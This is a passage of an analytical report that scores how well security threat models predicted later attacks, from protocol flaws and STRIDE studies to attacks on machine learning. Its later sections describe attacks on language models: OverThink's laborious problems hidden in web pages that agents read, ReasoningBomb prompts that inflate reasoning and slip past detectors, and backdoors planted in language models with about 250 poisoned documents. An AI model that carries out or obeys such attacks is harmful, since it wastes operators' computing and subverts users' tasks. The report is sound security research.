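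A lecture from the University of Edinburgh lists published attacks on several protocols in use, including the public-key version of Kerberos (a widely used login system) and a single sign-on protocol (which lets people use one login for many websites). The Kerberos attack closely resembled Lowe's and led Microsoft to issue a security update. This is better evidence for the method than the 1978 protocol alone, because Kerberos had real users.

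Lowe's proof assumes that an intruder cannot guess keys, that secret keys stay secret, and that nobody can alter an encrypted message without the key. Lowe points out that the last assumption can fail under cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting a long message in pieces, because an intruder can sometimes split the message into parts that are still valid. The proof does not apply in that case. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the corrected protocol secure against any active attack if programmers build it from standard encryption methods that are themselves provably secure.

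### Attacks outside the model

Two famous attacks of the same decade lay outside the model. In 1996, the year of Lowe's FDR paper, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer took to use it. The Dolev–Yao model represents the contents and order of messages but not how long anything takes, so FDR could not have found this attack. The idea that equipment can leak secrets was not new, since Ware's 1970 report had mentioned recording the radiation from electronic equipment. But people who checked protocols had no way to represent such leaks in their models.

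In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a standard format for messages encrypted with RSA, the best-known public-key method. The format requires padding around the message, and many servers returned an error if the padding was wrong after decryption. An attacker who had recorded somebody's encrypted message could send the server perhaps a million altered versions of it and gradually recover the contents from the pattern of errors. Each response gave the attacker a small hint about the message. Lowe's model cannot express such partial information, because an intruder in the model reads everything with the key and nothing without it.

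The most striking case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) close to the kind of verified kernel that Karger and Schell had recommended. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 enforces confidentiality, meaning that one program cannot obtain another's data unless the security policy allows it. According to Böhme, 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof. In January 2018, researchers disclosed an attack called Spectre. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting them early. When the guess depends on a secret, small differences in timing can reveal the secret, even on a machine running seL4.

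This leak belongs to a broad class that was already known. Kocher's attack was 17 years old when Murray's group explicitly left timing out of the proof. Böhme counts the leak, like the one in Android's cropping tool, as the result of a requirement that nobody had thought of, which seems too generous to the people who were surprised. Nobody had foreseen the mechanism, though, which was a feature of almost every fast processor. Spectre broke the confidentiality that most people would have thought the proof guaranteed, but it did not show a mistake in the proof.

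Adding the missing property afterwards is hard. Böhme notes that one could forbid the processor to guess ahead at branches that depend on secrets, which would deal with Spectre. One could also require that the pattern of memory use not depend on secrets, to deal with Meltdown, a related attack. But processors have many such shortcuts and designers will add more, so restoring the guarantee would require describing them all.

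### STRIDE on a small diagram

Most software is too large and too vaguely specified for an exhaustive search, so companies rely on people with a checklist. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat:

- *Spoofing*: pretending to be another user or program.
- *Tampering*: changing data without permission.
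- *Repudiation*: doing something and then being able to deny it.
- *Information disclosure*: obtaining private information.
- *Denial of service*: making a system unavailable to its users.
- *Elevation of privilege*: gaining powers that the system reserves for others.

The analyst starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves between people, programs and storage. For example, the diagram might show a newspaper's reader sending requests to a web service, which looks up subscriptions in a database. Each type of element on the diagram is open to certain categories of threat.

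| Element | Type | Categories to consider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Somebody logs in with a subscriber's password |
| Web service | Process | All six | A subscriber obtains an editor's powers |
| Subscriber database | Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | An employee copies the list of subscribers |
| Four data flows (request, reply, query, result) | Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | An eavesdropper reads a password on its way to the service |

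Even this toy system gives 23 combinations: 2 for the reader, 6 for the service, 3 for the database and 12 for the flows. For each one, the analyst consults a catalogue of "threat trees", which break a category down into concrete threats, and then drops any that the system's assumptions rule out. Threats to a login procedure, for instance, are irrelevant if the system has none.

STRIDE's grid is deductive, but it predicts very little because almost any attack fits under one of its six headings. Lowe's attack is a case of spoofing, yet an analyst who writes "spoofing" next to Bob's correspondent has not found the attack. The concrete content comes from the catalogue, which somebody had to write beforehand from what they already knew. STRIDE is therefore closer than it looks to the baseline of carrying old attacks over to new systems.

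### How much of the list people find

Microsoft used STRIDE on all its products but never published figures on how well it worked. The first measurements came from a university course in Belgium. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. The average team put in 25 hours of work.

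Precision was 81%, but recall was 36%. An average team found 21 correct threats and overlooked 39. Results varied widely. One team found 53 and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall would have been about 29%. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats, and the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams did worst on denial-of-service threats, overlooking almost three for each one they found. In the third year, 16 more students analysed a version of the system that already had login and permission controls, and did slightly worse.

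*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 110 first-year master's students in 27 teams. The teams analyzed a home monitoring system in which sensors for smoke, temperature and so on report through a gateway to a cloud service. Fourteen teams used STRIDE as described above, going through the diagram element by element. The other 13 used a variant that examines interactions, such as "the sensor sends data to the gateway". The teams had four hours of training and four hours for the analysis.

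| Study and group | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 13 | 60% | 49% |

The difference in recall between the two variants was statistically significant, although Shostack, who had led Microsoft's work on threat modelling, had written in *Threat Modeling* (2014) that both lead to the same number of threats. The two studies used different systems, versions of STRIDE and scoring rules, so their results are not enough to conclude that the students of 2018 were more thorough and less accurate than the earlier ones. In both studies, a typical team overlooked between roughly 40% and 70% of the threats it was supposed to find.

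In the same book, Shostack wrote that current methods were good enough for people of varied backgrounds to find threats. Most of the students found STRIDE fairly easy, and most of what they reported in the first study was right, which supports his claim, but finding some threats is much easier than finding most of them.

The kinds of threats that Tuma and Scandariato's students found matter more for prediction than the totals. The students mostly came up with well-known attacks, such as phishing, SQL injection and password theft. They did better with outsiders than with insiders, and many of the insider threats they reported were unrealistic. Lowe's attack was an insider attack, so the students were weak in an area where a good analyst could have found something new.

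Experienced analysts might do better than students, but there is less evidence about them. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry. People who assessed risk at the start of the analysis found twice as many high-priority threats as people who left it to the end, but the second group found more threats of medium and low priority. Recall counts all these threats equally, so a team could have low recall and still have found the threats worth paying to prevent.

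### Who writes the answer key

To calculate recall, the researchers needed a complete list of the threats to each system. In the Belgian study, two of the researchers went through Microsoft's catalogue and decided which threats applied. They scored the teams' reports independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so if a student had thought of a realistic attack that was not in the catalogue, they would have counted it as an error.

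Tuma and Scandariato's experiment also used answer keys written by a researcher, one for each team's diagram. Recall in both studies therefore measures how much of an expert's list a group of students could reproduce, not how many of the attacks that later appeared were on the students' lists. Students would have lost no points for missing Spectre if the expert had missed it too. The precision of 81% means that two experts found 81% of the threats plausible. It does not show how many came true, since nobody attacked the newspaper system.

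An expert's answer key is useful for comparing methods or for teaching, but it doesn't help with the failures that ended the protocol checkers' guarantees, because there the experts themselves lacked a premise. Shostack describes a technique for that problem called "looking in the seams". Two teams whose products exchange data meet to compare what each assumes about the other, such as which of them checks that the data is valid. Where their answers differ, an attacker may find an opening. Bleichenbacher's attack exploited roughly this kind of gap, between the people who designed a format and the people who wrote error messages. Shostack lists the technique as experimental because there is little advice on how to make it work.

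### Language models as threat modellers

Large language models can read a system's documentation and list threats in minutes, which removes much of the labour that made STRIDE slow. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool and tried to replace the expert's answer key with something more objective. They used two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with security flaws for training: AzureGoat, with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a pretend bank with 63. They gave descriptions and diagrams of each to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules based on STRIDE. An expert then judged whether any threat on each list described a known flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

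ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, or 93%, and Microsoft's tool covered 39, or 56%. This somewhat overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage, because its total for VulnBank combines two runs with extra documentation. With only the basic description, it still covered 53, or 76%. Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in an AI customer support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, and ThreMoLIA's best runs found them all. A fixed library of rules can't include threats to a kind of component its writers didn't consider, whereas GPT-5's training data presumably included such threats.

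These figures measure only recall, because Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives. They argue that a threat with no matching flaw may still be valid, since the number of valid threats has no upper limit. That is fair, but recall alone is easy to inflate. GPT-5 may also have seen the two applications in training. The group renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

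Language models have done less well in tests against people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists by novices and experts, for two systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. A program matched the threats by comparing the meanings of their descriptions, and it may have made some mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the language models, like the students, were better at finding common threats.

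*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on an easier task: deciding which STRIDE categories applied to each of six described threats to 5G mobile networks. The best accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision and lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar. According to a summary from Carleton University, typical errors included missing second-order threats, which follow from the first effect of an attack. Predicting new attacks requires the ability to identify such threats.

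Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, found that several models imitating a meeting between colleagues could produce more accurate and more comprehensive lists of privacy threats. Newer models now outperform most of those in these experiments, so the scores probably understate what a tool could do by the end of 2026.

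Higher scores on the same tests would not settle whether language models can foresee attacks. A training application contains flaws that people already know about and want to teach others. A tool that finds all 70 has shown that it can recognise known kinds of flaw in a new setting, which is valuable to a company about to launch a product but is again the baseline for prediction. To test foresight, researchers could compare dated threat models that companies wrote before launching their products with the flaws and attacks that came to light over the following years. For a language model, the test would have to be stricter and count only classes of attack that nobody had described before its training data ended.

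## 2005–2014: the first classification of attacks on machine learning and what later filled it

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out the Berkeley classification of attacks, which the SpamBayes paper later used, when few people had tried to attack a system that learns from data. This threat model is old enough that we can check its predictions against later attacks.

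Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches a network for break-ins. Experts traditionally wrote the rules for such programs, and the rules often missed new kinds of attack. A program that learns what normal traffic looks like can flag any traffic that differs, but attackers may be able to influence what it learns.

### Three axes and eight cells

The classification has three axes:

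- *Influence* concerns the attacker's access. *Causative* attacks are what this field now calls poisoning. *Exploratory* attacks work on the finished system, mainly through evasion but also by probing it for information.
- *Security violation* concerns the result. An *integrity* attack gets something harmful accepted as normal. An *availability* attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes "effectively unusable".
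- *Specificity* runs from *targeted* attacks, which concern one input or a few, to *indiscriminate* ones, where any success will do.

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) sorted the published research into the resulting eight cells. This sorting helps separate forecasts from attacks that people already knew about.

| Influence | Violation | Specificity | Attacker's aim, 2006 | Research listed in 2008 |
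|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Get a specific intrusion accepted | A theorem (1993), attack on a virus detector (2006) |
| Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Get at least one intrusion accepted | The same |
| Causative | Availability | Targeted | Make the system unusable for one person or service | A theorem (1993), attacks on virus and worm detectors (2006–2007), SpamBayes (2008) |
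| Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | Make the learner unusable | The same |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Find an accepted intrusion among a few possibilities | Break-ins that mimic normal programs (2002), disguised spam (2004–2007) |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Find any accepted intrusion | Disguised spam (2004–2007), disguised network attacks (2006) |
| Exploratory | Availability | Targeted | Find a set of points that the learner misclassifies | Ordinary denial of service (2006) |
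| Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | No entry of its own | Ordinary denial of service (2006) |

The 2006 table has seven entries for eight combinations, because the indiscriminate exploratory availability attack has no entry of its own. The group's table of defences also lacks a separate entry for it. By 2008 Barreno had thought of an example of each of the eight.

### Which cells were forecasts

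Including evasion in the classification took little foresight, because such attacks were already known. By 2004 researchers had published ways to get spam past a learning filter by adding innocent words. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) remark in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that most of the known attacks by real spammers were evasion attacks.

Poisoning was closer to a forecast. The only earlier work on poisoning that Barreno lists is a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. They proved that an attacker who controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on new cases to ε or below. For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the examples. The theorem shows that poisoning is possible in principle, but it does not describe an attack on a real system.

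Practical attacks appeared in September 2006, six months after the classification. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song mistrained Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise viruses that keep changing their form. They could make it miss viruses or block harmless traffic. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked Autograph, which watched for infected machines and wrote rules to block whatever they sent. A machine that pretended to be infected could send imitations of legitimate traffic, and Autograph would then block the legitimate traffic too. Neither team belonged to the Berkeley group, so their work is better evidence than the SpamBayes experiment. The forecast was correct, but it came so shortly before the attacks that both teams had probably started work before they could have read the classification.

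Barreno and colleagues also worked out how much effort one kind of poisoning would take. Their imaginary detector treats everything within a fixed distance of the average of its training data as normal, and it retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker can keep sending points that lie just inside the edge, in the direction of the intrusion that the detector should one day let through. Each point drags the average a little further. If the detector started with N legitimate points, then moving its centre by D times its radius takes at least

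N × (e^D − 1)

attack points. For a detector trained on 1,000 points, that means about 1,700 attack points for a shift of one radius and about 19,000 for a shift of three. The result looks reassuring for defenders, since the effort grows exponentially. It depends on the detector never discarding old data, though, and Huang and colleagues point out that such a detector also becomes slow to adapt when legitimate traffic changes.

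The 2006 paper also remarks that gradual poisoning "may be difficult to detect", a forecast more specific than any cell in its classification. Members of the group later tested this on a detector of unusual traffic in a large network. In their scenario, an attacker adds junk traffic during training and increases the amount by between 1% and 15% a week, so that the detector comes to treat heavy traffic as normal and misses a later flood. The faster schedules worked within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

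In that case, as with SpamBayes, the Berkeley group confirmed its own idea. Barreno states that the group used the taxonomy to find parts of it that had received little attention, and designed the SpamBayes attacks to fill one. The second of those attacks targeted a single expected e-mail, such as a rival's bid, and kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time when the attacker knew enough about its wording.

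The remaining category is exploratory availability. In 2008 Barreno could list only ordinary denial-of-service attacks there, aimed at systems that did not learn, and the group did not later develop any that would fit it. This category is therefore the best test of whether the classification could point to a new kind of attack.

### Slowing a model down

Under the 2006 definition, an availability attack works by causing wrong answers, so making a filter give the right answer an hour late does not count. In the thesis, Barreno loosened the definition to denial of service, "usually via false positives", and gave two examples that don't involve touching the training data. An attacker could send attacks that seem to come from an innocent machine, so that the detector blocks that machine, or could exploit a learning component that takes a lot of computing.

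Spam filters had recently acquired such a component. In 2006 spammers began putting their text into images, which text-based filters could not process, so some filters began analysing the images. This took much longer than analysing text. Barreno suggested that an attacker could send many e-mails with images, so that processing them would delay or even block other messages.

Nobody seems to have pursued this. When Huang and colleagues restated the classification in 2011, they again defined availability by errors. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) did the same. It discussed how each class of attack would apply to a program that detects malicious PDF files, but gave no example for exploratory availability. It described such attacks as possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest".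 Blaine Nelson, who had helped to write the 2006 paper, also co-wrote this chapter.

This was a reasonable view in 2014. Image spam had declined, perhaps because pictures took more of spammers' time and bandwidth than text did. A typical classifier also did about the same amount of work on every input of a given size, so an attacker had little to exploit.

Large neural networks changed that. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that two inputs of the same length can need very different amounts of time and energy. One reason is that a language model splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking others into fragments. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens, or 7 with one typing error. More tokens require more computation, and a translation model also repeats much of its calculation for every token it produces, so a long output takes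 a lot of time and energy. The other reason is that some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some inputs leave few zeros to skip.

The group searched for the inputs that soaked up the most energy and called them sponge examples. The results varied widely by task.

| Target | Length of input | Energy used, compared with ordinary text | Time taken, compared with ordinary text |
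|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 27× | 21× |
| Translating English into French (2014 test) | 15 | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| Translating English into German (2018 test) | 15 | 31× | 26× |
| Microsoft's Azure translation service | 50 | Not measured | Up to 6,000× |

The most striking result came from Azure, a commercial service whose workings the group did not know. In each of four runs, the attack raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The factor of 6,000 is in large part because the starting value was tiny, but six seconds is a long time to wait for a 50-character translation. The attack counts as *demonstrated* because the target was a live product. The group told Microsoft about it before publication.

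Random gibberish also worked surprisingly well. On the pronoun task it took 10 times as long to process as ordinary text, about half the effect of a sponge example, so an attacker would not have needed much skill. The effect on image recognition was weak from the start. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study of image classifiers could not reproduce the original results and found that energy use rose by at most about 3%.

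The first published demonstration came twelve years after Barreno's example. How well the two match is debatable. Barreno had in mind a flood of messages that each took a lot of processing, whereas a sponge example is a single short input that takes far more processing than others of its size. Gu and colleagues use this difference to separate ordinary overload from the attacks in their survey. But both methods make a learning component do too much work in order to cause delay, an aim that the definitions of 2006, 2011 and 2014 had left out.

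Shumailov and colleagues started from the "security triad" of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which security engineers had used long before anyone worried about machine learning. Most known attacks on learning systems concerned the first two, so they asked about the third. They also drew on older attacks that drain phone batteries, and on Spectre, which exploits a processor's shortcuts. As far as they knew, theirs was the first denial-of-service attack on the learning part of a system. They noted that a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST mentioned availability but gave no examples. It matters for the score that they deduced the attack, but also that a general list and some analogies would have been enough to do so.

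### Slowdown attacks since 2020

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) soon extended the idea in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, planting the slowdown during training so that the finished model wasted energy on every input. Two of them, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, had also co-written the 2014 chapter that left out such attacks. The effect was modest. Gu and colleagues report that, in a simulation, an attacker who controlled 5–15% of the training updates could raise energy use by a factor of up to about 1.57.

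Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, gave attackers much more to work with. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ × (L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The user controls the first directly. The model decides how long to reason, and its provider bears the cost if the user pays a flat subscription. An attacker therefore wants a short prompt that leads to very long reasoning.

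In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid irrelevant but laborious problems in web pages and documents that models read while working for a user. The models worked through these problems and still answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. The attack increased the amount of reasoning by a factor of up to 46 on one standard set of questions, by 12 to 13 on two others, and by up to 17 for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf.

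Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts and tested them on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The prompts produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions, and detectors that checked both prompt and response missed 98.4% of them. In a simulation where 10% of the traffic was malicious, the attackers took up 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the service's capacity for everyone else. If the 10% refers to requests, each malicious one must have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, well above the average in the experiments, so the simulation may describe an unusually severe attack.

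Gu and colleagues are sceptical about large multiples in general. Some attacks push a model to the maximum length its operator allows, so the multiple mostly reflects that limit. Whether a slower model brings down a service also depends on time limits and spare capacity. They describe an independent test of four slowdown attacks on 15 versions of one family of object detectors used in self-driving cars. The attacks did not carry over from one version to another, and each of three defences removed their main effect.

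There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal slowing a model with specially written inputs. The class has therefore stayed at *demonstrated* since 2020, though the number of experiments has grown quickly.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning has gone further. The Gmail campaigns of 2017 came about eleven years after the first practical attacks in research.

The most important later development was the backdoor. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained an image recogniser that worked normally until a small pattern appeared in the picture. A sticker on a stop sign could make it classify the sign as a speed limit. This is a causative integrity attack, but it fits the specificity axis badly. The attacker makes a mark that causes an error on any input that carries it, rather than choosing one input in advance or seeking errors on inputs in general. Nothing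 in the 2006 table would have led a reader to expect this. The trap door that Karger and Schell put into Multics in the 1970s was a better hint, because it also did nothing until somebody triggered it.

Researchers long measured poisoning by the attacker's share of the training data, as Kearns and Li had done. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share can matter much less than the number of poisoned documents. They planted a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The 1993 theorem concerns a learner's overall error rate, and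 a model with a backdoor makes its errors only when the trigger appears, so the two results are consistent.

The backdoor in that experiment made the models produce gibberish, so it belongs in the availability column. Causing gibberish is far from making a model do something dangerous on command, and the largest models of 2025 had many more than 13 billion parameters. Still, an attacker does not need much money to publish 250 web pages.

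### Evasion

Evasion was already in use before 2006, so its later history shows how much a known class of attack can still surprise people. Early theory covered only simple classifiers. Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to a wider family of classifiers, including programs that detect malicious PDF files. Their method changed a file step by step, each time in the direction that most lowered the score the classifier used to flag it as malicious. It worked even when the attacker could not see the classifier and had to develop the attack on an imitation they had built themselves.

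In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the best image recognisers of the day would mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. In the classification, this is an ordinary exploratory integrity attack. But the Berkeley group had pictured an intruder who disguises an attack as something normal, and this attack needed no disguise because the altered picture looked the same as the original.

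Evasion remains unsolved. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. Two years later, some of the same researchers tested three defenses for Go programs, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

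### Copying a model

In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how many times an attacker would have to query a classifier to find its weak spots. They proved that a manageable number of queries is enough for linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each feature of the input. Barreno and colleagues cited this work in 2006 and warned that "a few well-chosen probes" might reveal a learner's state to someone who knew which algorithm it used.

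In both papers, learning about the model was a step towards evading it, and neither group treated the model itself as worth stealing. That changed when companies began to sell access to models by the query. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models that they could reach only through the services of Amazon and BigML, using between 650 and about 4,000 queries for each. They adapted Lowd and Meek's method for services that return only a label. This was eleven years after the first paper, though for most of that time few companies sold access to models.

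Today's language models are too large to copy parameter by parameter, but a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These accusations come from competitors, but they are detailed enough that this report treats model copying as *realized*, roughly ten years after it was first demonstrated.

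Copying a model does not fit properly into the 2006 classification. It is an exploratory attack, but it makes the model neither less accurate nor less available, and the victim may not notice anything.

### The missing violation

Privacy is the clearest omission from the Berkeley group's 2006 classification. The group mentioned in passing that attacks might make a learner "report information about its internal state". Later in the paper, they noted that someone who knows where a classifier draws the line between normal and suspicious might infer confidential information about its training data. But none of the classification's axes covered either possibility.

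The reason is probably that the group was concerned with protecting intrusion detectors. An intrusion detector guards other computers, so they asked how an attacker might evade or disable it. Its training data was network traffic, which they did not treat as an asset. Once people trained models on medical records and private messages, the same questions did not cover what mattered most, the privacy of the training data.

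In 2011 Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of security violation, which raised the number of cells in the classification from eight to twelve. They acknowledged that the original version had not captured it. They had earlier work to go on. Geneticists had shown in 2008 that they could tell from a study's published averages whether a particular person's DNA was included, and by 2011 computer scientists had developed a mathematical guarantee against such leaks, called differential privacy.

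Huang and colleagues expected two kinds of attack. The first was to probe a finished model for information about its training data. Reza Shokri and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with *membership inference*, working out whether a given record was in the training set. They trained models on shopping records using Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Their guesses were right 94% of the time for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 2023 researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT, some containing personal details, for about $200 in fees.

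Their other, much less obvious suggestion was that an attacker who supplies part of the training data might manipulate the model into revealing the parts that other people supplied. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which poisoned PDF files would help to expose who had written other files. In 2022, eleven years after the prediction, Tramèr and colleagues carried out such an attack in an experiment. By poisoning less than 0.1% of the data, they made membership inference between 10 and 100 times as effective. The prediction may be the best single forecast in this line of work, because it specified a mechanism and an effect and could easily have been wrong.

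### Scoring the classification

| Attack class | What the Berkeley group had published | First practical demonstration | Known use by attackers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Two cells, 2006 | Before 2006 | Before 2006 | Not a forecast |
| Poisoning to get harmful input accepted | Two cells, 2006 | 2006 | By 2017 | Hit |
| Poisoning to get good input rejected | Two cells, 2006 | 2006 | None established | Hit |
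| Slowing down a trained model | A cell for errors, 2006; an example, 2008 | 2020 | None established | Partial hit |
| Copying a model | Probing as a step towards evasion, 2006 | 2016 | Reported 2025–2026 | Miss |
| Inferring training data | A remark, 2006; a category, 2011 | 2016 | None established | Miss in 2006, hit in 2011 |
| Poisoning to expose other people's data | A sentence, 2011 | 2022 | None established | Miss in 2006, hit in 2011 |

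Excluding evasion, the 2006 classification contained three forecasts. Two were hits and one was a partial hit, so precision was 67%, or 83% if the partial hit counts as half. Six classes appeared after it, so recall was 33%, or 42% with the same half credit. With so few classes, these percentages depend heavily on how the classes are counted. If backdoors counted as a separate class, recall would fall to 29% or 36%.

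Poisoning is the main reason to call the classification a prediction. In March 2006, when there was a theorem but no practical attack, the group described who would carry one out, with what access and for what purpose. People outside the group then published such attacks, and criminals eventually tried them. The availability column also had some practical value, even while nobody cared about it. A mail administrator who took Barreno's example seriously in 2008 could have limited the time the filter spent on each message. In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues recommended much the same defence, a limit on the energy or time a model may use, and Gu and colleagues still favour such limits.

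The case against crediting the classification with predicting later attacks is strongest for slowdown attacks. The Berkeley group defined the relevant cell in terms of errors, so sponge examples fit only if we widen it afterwards, which is easy to do with broad categories. The people who knew the classification best did not use it to find the attack, and some of them wrote that the cell was uninteresting. The general triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability was also a strong alternative. Crossing it with "during training" and "after training" would have given six boxes with room for every class in the table, including the ones the Berkeley group missed. Those boxes are so vague that they could hardly have failed, but using them would have prompted the group to ask about secrets.

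On balance, the group predicted practical poisoning, but only very shortly before it appeared. Their table had a category that slowdown attacks could fit, but the only actual prediction of them was Barreno's remark about image spam, which was specific enough that it could have been proved wrong. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the remark.

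## 2009–2017: the argument over defending against attacks nobody has seen

From 2009 researchers argued about how much effort defenders should put into preventing attacks that nobody had yet carried out. Some precautions, such as a time limit on a spam filter, take little effort. Most hypothetical attacks are harder to prevent, and anyone with a threat model can think of more of them than defenders have the resources to address. Benjamin Rubinstein contributed to both sides of the argument. While at Berkeley he co-wrote a mathematical argument for reacting to attacks as they occur, and five years later he co-wrote the chapter in which Biggio and colleagues recommended anticipating them.

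### Simulating the attack before release

Biggio and colleagues describe ordinary defence as a reactive arms race of the kind that builders of spam filters knew well. A spammer writes "che4p" instead of "cheap", the designer retrains the filter, and the spammer looks for another way to evade it.

In the proactive version, the designer attacks and repairs the filter before releasing it. The designer first chooses a scenario, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they know (the training data, for instance, or only the filter's verdicts on messages they send) and what they can change. If the scenario is precise enough, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. The designer adds the resulting attack samples to the training or test data, measures how far the filter's performance falls, and repeats this for attackers who know more or can do more.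 An attacker with perfect knowledge gives the worst case. The designer then repairs the weaknesses and tests the new design the same way, although the chapter leaves the choice of repair to each application.

The group expects a classifier like this to stay useful for longer and need less supervision, because an attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a new weakness. That is plausible, but the group ran simulations and did not track filters in use. They also concede that the method does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. The method also depends on which scenarios the designer chooses to simulate, and in the same chapter the group set aside the availability attacks that sponge examples later made practical.

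### Why lists of defences only grow

A simulation can show that an attack would work, but it can't show that anybody will carry it out, or that a defence against it is necessary. According to Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, no observation could refute a claim that a defence is necessary. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can observe that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure, because one that has come to no harm so far may just have been lucky.
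2. To refute the claim "you must do X to be secure", somebody would have to produce a system that is secure without X. Nobody can identify such a system, so no observation can refute the claim.
3. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a set of defences is *sufficient*. New information can therefore add a defence to the list but can't remove one.
4. When two defences both rest on claims that nobody can test, the only way to rank them is to judge whose assumptions sound more plausible.

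Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience does not refute the advice to use longer passwords, since somebody could still guess his.

A more modest claim is that X *improves* security. We could test this by comparing people who use X with people who don't. If those who use it suffer less harm, that supports the claim. If there is no difference, supporters of X can still defend it in several ways. X may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may have had an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, a meaningful comparison would probably involve millions of users over several years. Each of these answers is sometimes right, but a supporter who can always give one of them will never have to give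 up X.

Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. A proof that a defence is *necessary* must assume that attackers can do something, such as steal a company's file of scrambled passwords, and nobody can refute such an assumption. Many possible attacks never happen, though some textbooks assume that attackers will use every available means, partly because a computer attack can cost so little.

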